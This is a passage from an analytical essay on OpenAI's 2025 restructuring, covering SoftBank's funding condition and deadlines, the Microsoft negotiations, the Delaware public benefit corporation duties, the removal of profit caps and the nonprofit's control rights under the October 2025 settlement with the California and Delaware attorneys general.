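| SoftBank's own expected share | up to $30 billion | up to $20 billion |

OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion. About $10 billion of that would have come from SoftBank itself and the rest from the investors it was bringing in. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, gave the same figures to reporters in May. SoftBank could reduce its next payment but apparently could not reclaim the April one, since the notice mentions no right to do so.

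The condition matters more to the May decision than the amounts. OpenAI had to recapitalize its waterfall, which means replacing the order of limited payments with shares. SoftBank would first receive convertible rights, which would become preferred shares in a new company once OpenAI met the condition. The notice did not require the nonprofit to give up control. SoftBank published it about five weeks before the reversal, while OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control, so SoftBank had no reason to word it to suit the May plan.

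SoftBank's notice to shareholders only summarised the contract, which may have said more. Reuters' *OpenAI Dials Back Conversion Plan, Nonprofit to Retain Control* described the round as contingent on a transition to "for-profit status", and Oreskovic thought the deal had originally required a fully for-profit corporation. But SoftBank later acted as though its summary was accurate. It paid the last $22.5 billion of its share on 26 December 2025 (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025), when the nonprofit controlled the business.

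### What a year in court could have cost

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. If a lawsuit by Jennings or Bonta had delayed it by a year, OpenAI would have missed SoftBank's deadline by many months and the deadline from the 2024 round by a few weeks. The money affected would have been

$$20+6.6=26.6\text{ billion dollars},$$

or about seven times OpenAI's projected revenue for 2024.

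If investors had withheld the $26.6 billion, OpenAI would have kept the shares they were buying, so it would not have lost the full amount. But it would have had to raise the money elsewhere in a hurry, while a state argued in court that the restructuring was unlawful. At the $300 billion valuation of the SoftBank round, $20 billion bought about 6.7 percent of the company. If a lawsuit had frightened new investors into valuing OpenAI at $200 billion, the company would have had to give up 10 percent for the same $20 billion. Investors could also have extended their deadlines, as they often do when the alternative is to damage a company they already own part of, though they would probably have wanted something in return.

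Delay could also have cost the nonprofit money. While the old structure lasted, Microsoft's target return grew by 20 percent a year, which on $92 billion is about $18 billion. David Schizer, the former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, pointed out that such increases came ahead of the nonprofit's claim on any remaining profits. They would have mattered only if OpenAI one day earned hundreds of billions of dollars, but OpenAI relied on that possibility when it argued that the nonprofit would become wealthy.

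### Tolerance and urgency

Two claims about investors are easy to confuse. The first is that OpenAI could reverse course because investors would tolerate nonprofit control. The second is that investors' deadlines made the reversal urgent, because a structure the states would accept soon was worth more to OpenAI than a better one it would have to defend in court for years.

There is good evidence that investors would tolerate nonprofit control. SoftBank did not insist on ending it. If it had, the board could have satisfied the attorneys general only by risking half of its largest funding round to date. On 5 May Altman called the new plan a compromise that worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to Reuters. He also said it was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed to raise money. He could hardly have told reporters anything else on the day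 he changed the plan, but SoftBank's payment in December showed that it was still willing to fund OpenAI.

Investors' willingness to accept the May plan cannot explain why the board preferred it, though. SoftBank's condition concerned the waterfall, and the December plan would have met it just as well, so the condition gave the board no reason to choose one plan over the other.

The deadlines help to explain why the state investigations, which had not deterred the board in December, might have had more effect by May. In December, a state lawsuit would have put at risk $6.6 billion that investors could not reclaim for another 21 months. By April, after the SoftBank agreement, it would also have put at risk $20 billion that OpenAI had only nine months to secure. The agreement therefore gave the two officials more leverage without any action on their part. OpenAI appears to have been planning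 its charitable work with the same deadline in mind. In April Chris Lehane, a senior executive, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that the board would use its new commission's advice to shape the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025".

OpenAI agreed to SoftBank's deadline while both investigations and Musk's lawsuit were under way, which weakens this argument. Perhaps its negotiators thought they could get the states to accept the December plan by the end of the year. They may also have noticed that the condition left them free to keep nonprofit control if they had to. No director has publicly described weighing the deadline against the risk of a lawsuit. The closest thing to an admission is the sentence in the 15 May letter about funding "conditioned on near-term structure changes", but the lawyers used it to explain why OpenAI had to restructure and did not connect it to the decision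 on control.

In the same passage, the lawyers said that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent rounds. They blamed the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests" and did not mention fear of the nonprofit's board. By then they had to justify a restructuring that left the board in charge, so blaming the unfamiliar securities was convenient. They didn't say how many investors had declined or name them, and OpenAI had still closed a record round. But their explanation matches the condition SoftBank had set weeks earlier, before either company had the May plan to defend.

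### Whether investors had agreed before 5 May

Taylor's statement and the 15 May letter both name the people the board heard from before it decided, and neither mentions an investor. But Altman told reporters that SoftBank was prepared to go ahead with its full $30 billion, according to Bass and Ghaffary's *Microsoft is key holdout for OpenAI restructuring plan*. This suggests that he had spoken to at least one investor, because a chief executive would be taking a considerable risk if he said that about a listed company without checking first. SoftBank did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

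SoftBank first responded publicly on 13 May, when Goto presented its annual results. He said that "nothing has really changed" and that the new direction was "something that we expected", according to NBC DFW, which quoted the company's translation of his Japanese. In the transcript in SoftBank's *SFTBY Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2025), he argued that reporters were wrong to say OpenAI had given up on becoming a for-profit, since the nonprofit was the holding company and the business sat underneath it. He added that "our investment is in the business vehicle" and that SoftBank hoped that business would grow.

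A Nikkei reporter then asked Goto about the size of the investment and what OpenAI had told SoftBank before the news came out. Goto answered only the question about size. When a second reporter asked whether OpenAI had explained where it was heading, he said that the two companies' conversations assumed the reorganisation would happen, but that "some people may intervene" and SoftBank could only wait.

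Goto may have said "something that we expected" because OpenAI had warned SoftBank, because he had drawn his own conclusion from the news from California and Delaware, or because he didn't want to look surprised. The English is also an interpreter's version of spoken Japanese, so the exact words are weak evidence. OpenAI probably sounded SoftBank out in advance, given how confident Altman was, but no public record shows when it did so or whether SoftBank could have said no.

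Goto also had reasons to sound relaxed. SoftBank had just arranged a $15 billion bridge loan to pay for its new OpenAI investment and another acquisition, and its banks were paying attention. Complaining publicly about OpenAI's structure would have hurt the value of shares SoftBank already held. SoftBank also gave up no protection by sounding relaxed, because it could still cut the December payment if the recapitalization failed. When a reporter asked whether that cut had been triggered, Goto said it had not.

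Oreskovic doubted that SoftBank's attitude would be typical. He noted that OpenAI expected to need trillions of dollars eventually and that other investors "may not be so accommodating". But other investors were accommodating in the 2025 round. SoftBank reported that its co-investors wanted more of the round than it had planned to offer them, and they put in $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). The directors could not have known any of this in May 2025, but it suggests that they had judged investors correctly.

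### Microsoft's separate negotiation

SoftBank could withhold money, but it apparently had no vote. Two people told Bass and Ghaffary that only OpenAI insiders, Microsoft and other early investors had a direct say in approving the restructuring. One person said Microsoft was the only investor OpenAI was negotiating with. These sources were anonymous and the article does not give the voting rules, so "veto" may be too exact a word. But Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, and Bass and Ghaffary called it the biggest holdout.

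Microsoft had further leverage over OpenAI through their partnership, which dated from 2019 and limited OpenAI's ability to raise capital until the two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Even if every other investor had been happy with the May plan, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's help to take full advantage of it.

Microsoft declined to comment on 5 May. Altman told reporters that there were "no changes to any existing investor relationships", although OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating theirs. The people who spoke to Bass and Ghaffary said that Microsoft wanted any new structure to protect its investment. One of them said the matters under discussion included Microsoft's equity stake, its licence to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Bass and Ghaffary did not report any of them saying that Microsoft objected to nonprofit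 control.

<br>

Microsoft had good reasons to stay quiet whatever it thought of the new plan. Welcoming the plan in public would have weakened its position in the talks, and complaining about the nonprofit would have helped Musk, who was suing Microsoft for allegedly helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. Microsoft's silence is therefore poor evidence that it either disliked the board's decision or had approved it.

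The talks between OpenAI and Microsoft nearly ran past SoftBank's deadline. The Decoder, following the Financial Times, reported that they had stalled and that the restructuring might slip into 2026. The companies disagreed about Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and about access to OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other companies build the models into their own software. They also disagreed about a clause that let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. City AM's *Microsoft negotiations threaten to delay OpenAI’s restructuring* reported that Nadella wanted the clause removed and that OpenAI was keeping it as leverage.

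A person familiar with the talks called the clause a form of "mutually assured destruction". The same person said that without a deal by the end of the year, OpenAI would not "be able to raise any money again", and that Altman knew it (Windows Central's *Microsoft wants to cut OpenAI’s “AGI escape hatch”* has the fuller remark). This is surely an exaggeration, and the source may have wanted to hurry one side, but it shows how seriously people close to the negotiation took the year-end deadline.

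By September, OpenAI and Microsoft were close to ending what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) called "painful negotiations". They announced their agreement on 28 October, the same day that the two attorneys general announced theirs. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI. OpenAI had previously been able to declare on its own that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now check such a claim (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft also received shares in the PBC without a cap on its returns.

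Bloomberg's *OpenAI Gives Microsoft 27% Stake, Completes For-Profit Shift* (2025) reports that the agreement took nearly a year to negotiate, so the talks must have begun around the time of the December plan. Microsoft was a problem for OpenAI under both plans, and keeping the nonprofit in control did not solve it, so Microsoft is unlikely to have caused the reversal. The long negotiation does strengthen the argument about urgency, though. OpenAI had less than eight months from 5 May to meet SoftBank's deadline, and it spent almost six of them getting Microsoft to agree. That would have left very little time to fight two states as well.

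### Whether calm investors mean an empty concession

Investors had reportedly disliked nonprofit control since Altman's dismissal, and they had lawyers to read the new plan closely. A sceptic could therefore take SoftBank's calm about the plan as a sign that the nonprofit was keeping very little control.

Investors could also have stayed calm because they cared much more about getting uncapped shares than about who controlled the company. To use invented figures, suppose an investment of $1 billion has a one in ten chance of growing to $30 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. It is worth $3 billion on average with no cap, and $700 million if returns are capped at seven times the investment. If an investor takes 20 percent off the value of the uncapped shares because the nonprofit's board makes her nervous, they are still worth $2.4 billion to her. That is more than three times the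 value of the capped interest, so she would accept the nonprofit's control even though she thinks it matters.

Much of the commentary in May followed this logic. Axios pointed out that a PBC doesn't limit investors' returns, and that investors already knew the structure from Anthropic. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Holds Out on OpenAI Nonprofit Plan* identified the end of the profit cap as the part of the announcement most likely to please investors.

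Investors may also have thought the board was unlikely to use its power against them again. Almost all its members had changed since it dismissed Altman, and Microsoft had some influence over the changes. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had objected to two possible directors because of their ties to competitors, and that one person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. He said Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff had "changed the calculus for us". After that, an investor could reasonably expect the nonprofit's directors to be cautious about confronting the company, even if their legal powers had not changed.

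That possibility partly supports the sceptic's argument. If investors don't fear the directors' power because they expect nobody to use it, it is a weaker safeguard than the May announcement implied. But investors were estimating their own returns, and had no reason to consider how the public might benefit if the directors did use that power, for instance to stop the release of a dangerous system.

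A completely empty concession should not have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but Altman suggested that this one might. He told reporters it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", according to O'Brien and Beaty (2025). He added that some investors didn't care about the mission and that he was "happy not to have their money". The remark was partly a boast, but he was admitting a disadvantage on a day when he needed to reassure investors. At the trial, Nadella similarly suggested that Microsoft might have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become a regular company. But he was comparing a regular company with a PBC, which OpenAI had chosen in December, before it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

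## What the May 2025 plan gave up and what it kept

OpenAI's May 2025 plan gave the nonprofit far more power than the December plan, but a weaker position than it had in the capped-profit company, which was still operating that summer. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have held shares and run charitable programmes. In the capped-profit company, it managed the business directly, its mission legally came before profit, and it owned whatever the company earned above the caps.

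Taylor described the new arrangement as "extremely close" to the existing one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Leadership would stay much the same at first, since he expected the same people to sit on both boards, but their legal duties would change more.

### Three structures side by side

OpenAI did not publish the full rules for any of the three structures, so the table combines OpenAI's statements with the rules Delaware law applies when a company makes no special arrangement.

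| | Capped-profit company (from 2019) | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the people in charge | The nonprofit's board runs the business through a managing company that the nonprofit wholly owns | OpenAI did not say; by default, shareholders elect a PBC's directors | The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them at any time |
| What duty they owe | To put the mission and the charter ahead of profit | To balance shareholders' financial interests, the people affected and the mission | The same balancing duty, unless OpenAI adopts a stricter one |
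| Limits on profit | Caps on investors' and employees' returns; the nonprofit owns the rest | Ordinary shares, reportedly without caps | Ordinary shares without caps |
| Who owns the technology and any AGI | The nonprofit governs any AGI, and Microsoft's licences end when the board declares it | OpenAI did not say; by default, the PBC | By default, the PBC; the nonprofit has "access" to its technology |
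| Who can enforce the mission | The attorneys general, through the nonprofit | Shareholders with at least 2 percent | Shareholders with at least 2 percent, and the attorneys general as far as the nonprofit's own powers reach |

The December column is the least certain because OpenAI did not explain who would elect the PBC's directors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of AI policy, complained within a day that nobody knew how OpenAI would distribute the voting rights. He feared that the PBC would gradually become a "normal company" while a rich nonprofit did charitable work alongside it.

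Outsiders knew only part of the 2019 structure because the operating agreement that gave the nonprofit its powers was not public. In 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, an interview recorded on 13 May, Rob Wiblin said he felt he was "taking crazy pills" because the public could not check whether the nonprofit was getting a good deal without knowing what it already had. Whitmer pointed out that a PBC would be better in this one respect because its certificate of incorporation is public.

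The plan also left unclear who would own AGI. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that under the existing structure, the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. *Not for Private Gain* quoted Altman telling a Senate committee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". In their letter of 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers wrote only that the nonprofit would "enjoy access to" the PBC's intellectual property and technology. Lovely inferred in Obsolete that the nonprofit would only have a licence, much like OpenAI's commercial partners. That reading is reasonable, but the lawyers listed technology alongside personnel and money as resources for charitable work, so they may not have meant to settle who would own AGI.

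### From putting the mission first to balancing it

The capped-profit company was a limited liability company (LLC). Delaware gives the people who set up an LLC wide freedom to change its managers' duties by contract, and OpenAI used that freedom. Under the operating agreement, the company's duties to the mission and to OpenAI's charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". A manager who cancelled a profitable product because it was dangerous would have been doing what the contract required. Not For Private Gain (2025) reproduces the passage in its follow-up letter to the attorneys general.

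A PBC's directors, by contrast, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. Section 362(a) of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* places this duty on the company, and Section 365(a) places it on the board. OpenAI planned to name its mission as the public benefit, which would keep the mission's wording but make it one of three considerations.

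The charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and to help it instead, shows the difference. The charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. If that happened, the LLC's managers would have to stop, even if investors lost everything, because their contract put the charter first. A PBC's directors would have to weigh that loss against the mission. They could decide to stop or to carry on, and a court would be unlikely to overrule either decision.

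Section 365(b) protects a director whose decision is "both informed and disinterested" unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to the people meant to receive the public benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The nonprofit's own directors do owe humanity a duty, and the attorneys general can enforce it.

Section 367 narrows enforcement further. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of a private PBC can sue over the balancing duty. At OpenAI's $300 billion valuation, that meant owning

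$$0.02\times 300=6\text{ billion dollars}$$

of shares. The threshold falls to $2 million of shares, if that is less, once a company lists on a national exchange. Whitmer's objection was that most shareholders able to bring such a case would want more profit, not less. The nonprofit would be an exception, but he doubted that a lawsuit would help it much. By the time a court ruled on the release of a dangerous model, the harm would have happened.

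### Would dismissing the directors help?

The nonprofit could appoint directors who shared its view of the mission and dismiss those who didn't. Not For Private Gain argued that this would not be enough, because a replacement director would owe the same balancing duty as her predecessor. Facing the same facts, she "might be required to make the same choice", even if she expected the nonprofit to dismiss her for it. Wiblin imagined the nonprofit firing one director after another and getting the same decision each time. 80,000 Hours went further in its introduction to the interview, claiming that by default a PBC's directors "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits".

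That claim is too strong. Section 365(b) protects a director who sacrifices profit for the mission as well as one who does the opposite, provided that she is informed, has no conflict of interest and doesn't make an absurd decision. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, wrote more accurately a month later that Delaware law "permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose", though it also permits the reverse. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe a later ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery that PBC directors selling control need not pursue the highest price for shareholders. That ruling came after mid-2025, but the wording of the statute already suggested the same conclusion.

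If directors have this much discretion, the nonprofit's power to appoint them matters more than its critics allowed. But the mission also depends on who the directors are. The operating agreement required even a director who cared mainly about revenue to put the mission first, and an attorney general could hold the nonprofit's board to that. Under the May plan, the nonprofit would have to notice such a director and be willing to remove her.

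Directors who sat on both boards would also have to put the mission first when acting for the nonprofit, but balance it against shareholders' interests when acting for the PBC. An investor unhappy with a costly safety decision might argue that a director serving two organisations wasn't disinterested. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by writing the priority of the mission into the PBC's certificate, so that both roles required directors to put it first. Its public statements in May did not promise to do so.

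### The control rights in the 15 May letter

The 5 May announcement did not define "control", and Bloomberg reported the next day that OpenAI had not settled whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. Rose Chan Loui told ProMarket that the nonprofit would need "outsize voting rights", since it seemed likely to hold a large stake but not a majority. Ordinary shares would not have given a minority holder control of the board.

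OpenAI's lawyers answered much of this in their letter to Bonta. They wrote that the nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". It would also have to consent to certain major decisions, including any change to the mission and any sale of the company or other change of control.

The nonprofit could remove directors without giving a reason, so it would not have to prove misconduct or wait for a term to end. Its consent right over the mission would stop investors and executives from rewriting the public benefit on their own. Its consent right over a sale would let it block a takeover by Microsoft, Musk or anyone else, even if the offer was large and every other shareholder wanted to accept it.

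The lawyers did not mention any right to stop the release of a model, set a safety budget or dismiss the chief executive. They wrote that the consent rights covered significant decisions "including" the ones they named, so the rights may have covered others. By default, though, a PBC's own board hires and fires its chief executive. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman directly in November 2023, but under the May plan it would have had to persuade the PBC's directors to dismiss him or replace them with people who would.

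Whitmer compared control to a lever that the nonprofit held itself in the LLC, whereas in a PBC it would only choose who held it. Not For Private Gain supported the point with *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), in which Delaware's supreme court observed that majority voting power does not by itself put a shareholder in active control of a company.

With the same people on both boards, the extra step could take an afternoon. If the boards had different members, it would become a serious obstacle, because the nonprofit's directors might learn about a dangerous release only after the PBC had approved it. In April, *Not for Private Gain* had asked that the nonprofit's board have its own staff and budget and get regular reports on anything that might conflict with the mission. Neither the May announcement nor the lawyers' letter offered these.

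### What the removal of a profit cap moves

OpenAI announced on 5 May that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The December plan had pointed the same way, but in April *Not for Private Gain* could report the end of the profit caps only as a rumour, which the follow-up letter later stated as fact.

The first investment round, in 2019, is the simplest example because OpenAI published its cap on returns, which was 100 times the investment. The investors included the venture firm Khosla Ventures but not Microsoft, according to Fortune (2019).

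Take an investor who put in $10 million, and call the amount that her stake would eventually pay without a cap $V$. With the cap, she keeps at most $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the rest. Without it, she keeps everything. Removing the cap therefore moves

$$\max(0,\;V-100\times 10\text{ million})$$

from the nonprofit to her. If her stake would pay $800 million, nothing moves, because she never reaches the cap. If it would pay $3 billion, the nonprofit loses $2 billion. The whole round raised a little over $100 million, so the same growth across all of it would move about $20 billion.

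The nonprofit was to receive PBC shares in exchange for its interests, so the $2 billion is not its net loss. But it is hard to work out how many shares would be fair. Suppose advisers think the stake has a one in ten chance of paying $3 billion and will otherwise stay below the cap. The nonprofit's claim on this one investment is then worth $200 million on average, before any discount for the wait. If they think the chance is one in a hundred, the claim is worth $20 million. The valuation therefore depends on a guess about how successful OpenAI will be, and the advisers making that guess work for a company whose investors gain from a low estimate.

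Altman argued that the caps no longer suited "a world of many great AGI companies." This implies that if several companies build AGI, any one of them is unlikely to earn the enormous profits that would have gone to the nonprofit. He may be right, but then the caps would rarely have cost investors anything. Investors could still have disliked the caps for being complicated, but it is harder to believe that this was their only complaint when they were putting in tens of billions of dollars in the hope of very large returns.

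The example understates the effect on later investors, whose caps were much lower. OpenAI negotiated these caps individually, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. An investor capped at seven times her money reaches the limit long before one capped at 100 times, so the nonprofit had more to lose on each dollar invested later. But some of the limits were already weakening, since Microsoft's target return rose each year and would double in about four years.

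A charity might reasonably prefer shares to a claim on profits above the caps, because the claim would pay nothing unless OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, while shares have value much sooner. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the exchange would give the nonprofit "more immediate access to capital". Wiblin, a critic of the plan, did not object in principle to removing the caps if the nonprofit got proper compensation.

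Yet the nonprofit's claim was designed for the outcome in which AGI made its owners extremely rich. In 2019 OpenAI expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. With ordinary shares, the nonprofit would get more if OpenAI was moderately successful, but it might get a much smaller fraction of the total if AGI created the extreme wealth that OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

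### A real concession or the same plan again?

The concession was substantial compared with the December plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost the power to choose the company's leaders and could have done little more than complain if they ignored the mission. Choosing a company's directors is real control, and parent companies commonly control their subsidiaries this way. Chan Loui, speaking the day after the announcement in *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, found "something to celebrate", though she wanted to see what would back up the announcement.

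The May plan also preserved the attorneys general's indirect authority over the business through their oversight of the nonprofit. Jennings or Bonta could at least sue the nonprofit's directors for failing to use their powers over the PBC.

Not For Private Gain was much more critical. It called the May plan "identical in most respects" to the December one and said the only difference OpenAI had stated publicly was some form of nonprofit control. It also reviewed the six safeguards it had listed in April. It concluded that, by default, the mission would no longer come before profit, leaders would have no enforceable duty to put the mission first, and the nonprofit would not own AGI. OpenAI would also remove the profit caps, and it had not said whether it would keep a majority of independent directors or its promise to stop and assist another project.

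In its introduction to the interview with Whitmer, 80,000 Hours called the concession "largely meaningless" and suggested that the plan was a "Trojan horse" for investors. Whitmer was more restrained. He thought it was a mistake to call the announcement a big shift, but he could see ways for it to turn out well and said people should be thankful that OpenAI was "shifting gears a little bit". Lovely argued that OpenAI had kept the appearance of nonprofit control while turning the nonprofit from an active manager into a shareholder that could hire and fire. He thought this was probably one reason investors were calm.

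Some of these criticisms came before the evidence that might have answered them. Not For Private Gain published its follow-up on 15 May, the same day that OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta, and deliberately relied only on what OpenAI had promised in public. It raised the concern that the nonprofit might not be able to dismiss directors. The lawyers' letter resolved that concern, as Lovely acknowledged when he published it. The nonprofit's power to replace the whole board at will and block a sale gives it more than the appearance of control.

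Dorff and Whitmer had seen the list of rights when they wrote in June. They accepted that the consent rights were necessary but called them "far from sufficient", because the PBC's directors would still be free to favour profit and the states might lose their power to enforce the mission. They warned that the attorneys general might find themselves "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment". This exaggerates the nonprofit's weakness, since few boards would ignore a body that could dismiss them immediately. But their criticism of the directors' legal duty is fair, because the nonprofit's power to dismiss directors did not change that duty.

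OpenAI could have met much of this objection without abandoning the PBC. Not For Private Gain proposed that the PBC's certificate of incorporation make the mission the directors' primary duty, backed by either stronger nonprofit powers or an independent enforcer. Whitmer admitted he didn't know how far a certificate could go, because the statute requires some balancing and shareholders might challenge anything that removed it. He suggested putting "a really heavy thumb on the scale", especially for decisions about the safety of advanced models.

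The dispute therefore depended on documents that OpenAI had not yet produced. Bonta's office told O'Brien and Beaty that its review of the plan remained "an ongoing matter". Under the terms OpenAI had disclosed by September, the nonprofit had won back the power to choose who ran the business but was losing the contract that required those people to put the mission first. This was a real concession, but a smaller one than most people would have understood from the announcement that the nonprofit would "retain control". In November, once the final terms were public, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

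### Which commercial aims survived

OpenAI kept nearly everything it wanted for its investors. They would get ordinary shares with no limit on returns, in a type of company they already knew from OpenAI's competitors. They were willing to keep funding OpenAI on these terms. OpenAI also kept its plan for a well-funded charitable arm.

The May plan also kept a less obvious aim, which was to let directors take investors' interests directly into account. In its December post, OpenAI complained that the existing structure prevented this. *Not for Private Gain* replied that the board could already consider investors whenever doing so served the mission, but could not favour them at the mission's expense. Both plans included a PBC's balancing duty, which would lift that restriction. OpenAI had therefore asked for the weaker duty that alarmed the critics in May, and the board kept it when it retreated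 on control.

OpenAI gave up its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control. Under the December plan, as far as outsiders could tell, investors and executives might eventually have elected the directors, sold the company or changed its mission over the nonprofit's objection. They would need the nonprofit's agreement for each of these under the May plan, and two state officials would be able to ask the nonprofit's directors why they had agreed.

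## What the October 2025 settlement and its first year show

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025, almost six months after its board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. By then both attorneys general had agreed not to object, in return for written commitments about how that control would work. Those terms and the year that followed help show how much the May concession was worth, but they are weak evidence of why OpenAI made it. Directors could use the nonprofit's control well or neglect it, whether they had kept it out of sincere belief or only to avoid a lawsuit.

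### What the states added to the May plan

In a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to oppose the deal if the information OpenAI had given his office was accurate. The next day, the Delaware Department of Justice listed much the same commitments from OpenAI as the memorandum contained. OpenAI had offered some of them by 15 May and accepted the others in the months of bargaining that followed.

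| | Offered by 15 May 2025 | Added by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the PBC's directors | The nonprofit alone appoints them and can remove them at any time | The nonprofit holds these powers through special shares, called Class N |
| Decisions that need the nonprofit's approval | Changes to the mission; a sale or other change of control | Also changes to the PBC's governance guidelines, most new shares that could vote on directors, and changes that weaken Class N |
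| Safety and security decisions | No special rule | PBC directors may consider only the mission |
| Stopping a release | No right mentioned | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt it |
| Directors who serve only the nonprofit | None promised | The committee's chair, and one more within a year |
| Access to technology and staff | Promised in general terms | Free of charge; the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two sides disagree |
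| Notice to the attorneys general | None promised | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new PBC mission or weaker Class N rights |

The rule on safety decisions is the most important addition. In May, Whitmer had been unsure how far a certificate of incorporation could tip a PBC's balancing duty toward the mission. OpenAI's certificate now bars directors from considering shareholders' interests when they make safety and security decisions. If a new model would earn $1 billion but might help criminals break into hospitals' computers, the directors cannot consider the $1 billion when deciding whether the model is safe to release.

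On other matters, the board still balances interests and decides how much weight to give each, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. The boundary is unclear. For example, lobbying against a safety law could affect the public more than many product launches, but the rule does not explicitly cover it.

The Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, has the power to halt a release. It already had this power under an unpublished OpenAI board resolution of September 2024. The states required OpenAI to keep the committee in the nonprofit and to sign a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety decisions. These requirements protected the committee's power from a restructuring that might have moved or weakened it.

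Both officials made their agreement depend on these commitments and kept the right to go to court, according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. But the memorandum does not make nonprofit control permanent. The board can give up the nonprofit's Class N shares, and the notice period gives an attorney general time to object or sue but no power to veto the decision.

### Who owns the company

The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and other investors and employees got the remaining 47 percent or so. OpenAI describes the nonprofit's stake as conventional equity that gains value in proportion to everyone else's.

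The stake was worth more than the $97.4 billion Musk had offered in February, but mainly because the company's value had risen. At that spring's $300 billion valuation, 26 percent would have been worth $78 billion. The comparison is also imperfect because Musk wanted to buy control, which the nonprofit kept.

Not For Private Gain compared the stake with the $30 billion that the Financial Times had reported in January 2025 as the likely figure. That would have been 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on whether the percentage was based on the valuation OpenAI was then seeking or its last completed one. The nonprofit therefore did better than it might have under the December plan. It is harder to say whether it did well enough, because it also gave up its right to all profits above the caps.

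Part of the compensation for that right was a warrant, which entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Ignoring any new shares, the company would have to be worth about

$$10\times 500\text{ billion}=5\text{ trillion dollars}.$$

The warrant would pay out in the same extreme outcome that OpenAI designed the profit caps for. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warrant replaces much of what it lost. Not For Private Gain also worried that the 15-year deadline would reward the nonprofit for favouring speed when it should be cautious.

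Shareholders have one power that OpenAI's May statements did not mention. They can remove a PBC director by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes the removal, the others need

$$\frac{66.7}{74}\approx 0.90,$$

or about 90 percent of the shares the nonprofit doesn't own. They could not reach that without Microsoft. For now this is a small weakness in the nonprofit's control, but it will grow if OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's percentage falls.

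### How the critics revised their views

Not For Private Gain had dismissed the May plan as mostly a repeat of the December plan, but in November it judged the final terms much better than OpenAI's original proposal. It compared eight features of the 2019 structure, the December plan and the October outcome. It found that the states had fully restored the requirement for a majority of independent directors, but had restored the mission's priority over profit only for safety and security. The PBC also had to adopt OpenAI's charter. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the charter's promise to stop and assist another project is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the PBC legally.

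The nonprofit did not recover its right to govern AGI or its claim on profits above the caps. The attorneys general had less to oversee, because the nonprofit no longer managed the business, but their oversight may have become more active. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. If the nonprofit plans to approve a major change, it must pay for any experts the state hires to review the change.

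Tyler Whitmer signed this assessment, which called the restructuring "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission despite the improvements. His view had changed little by September 2026, when he and four colleagues wrote a follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026). They called the restructuring a major loss for the public but said the nonprofit had at least kept its authority over safety.

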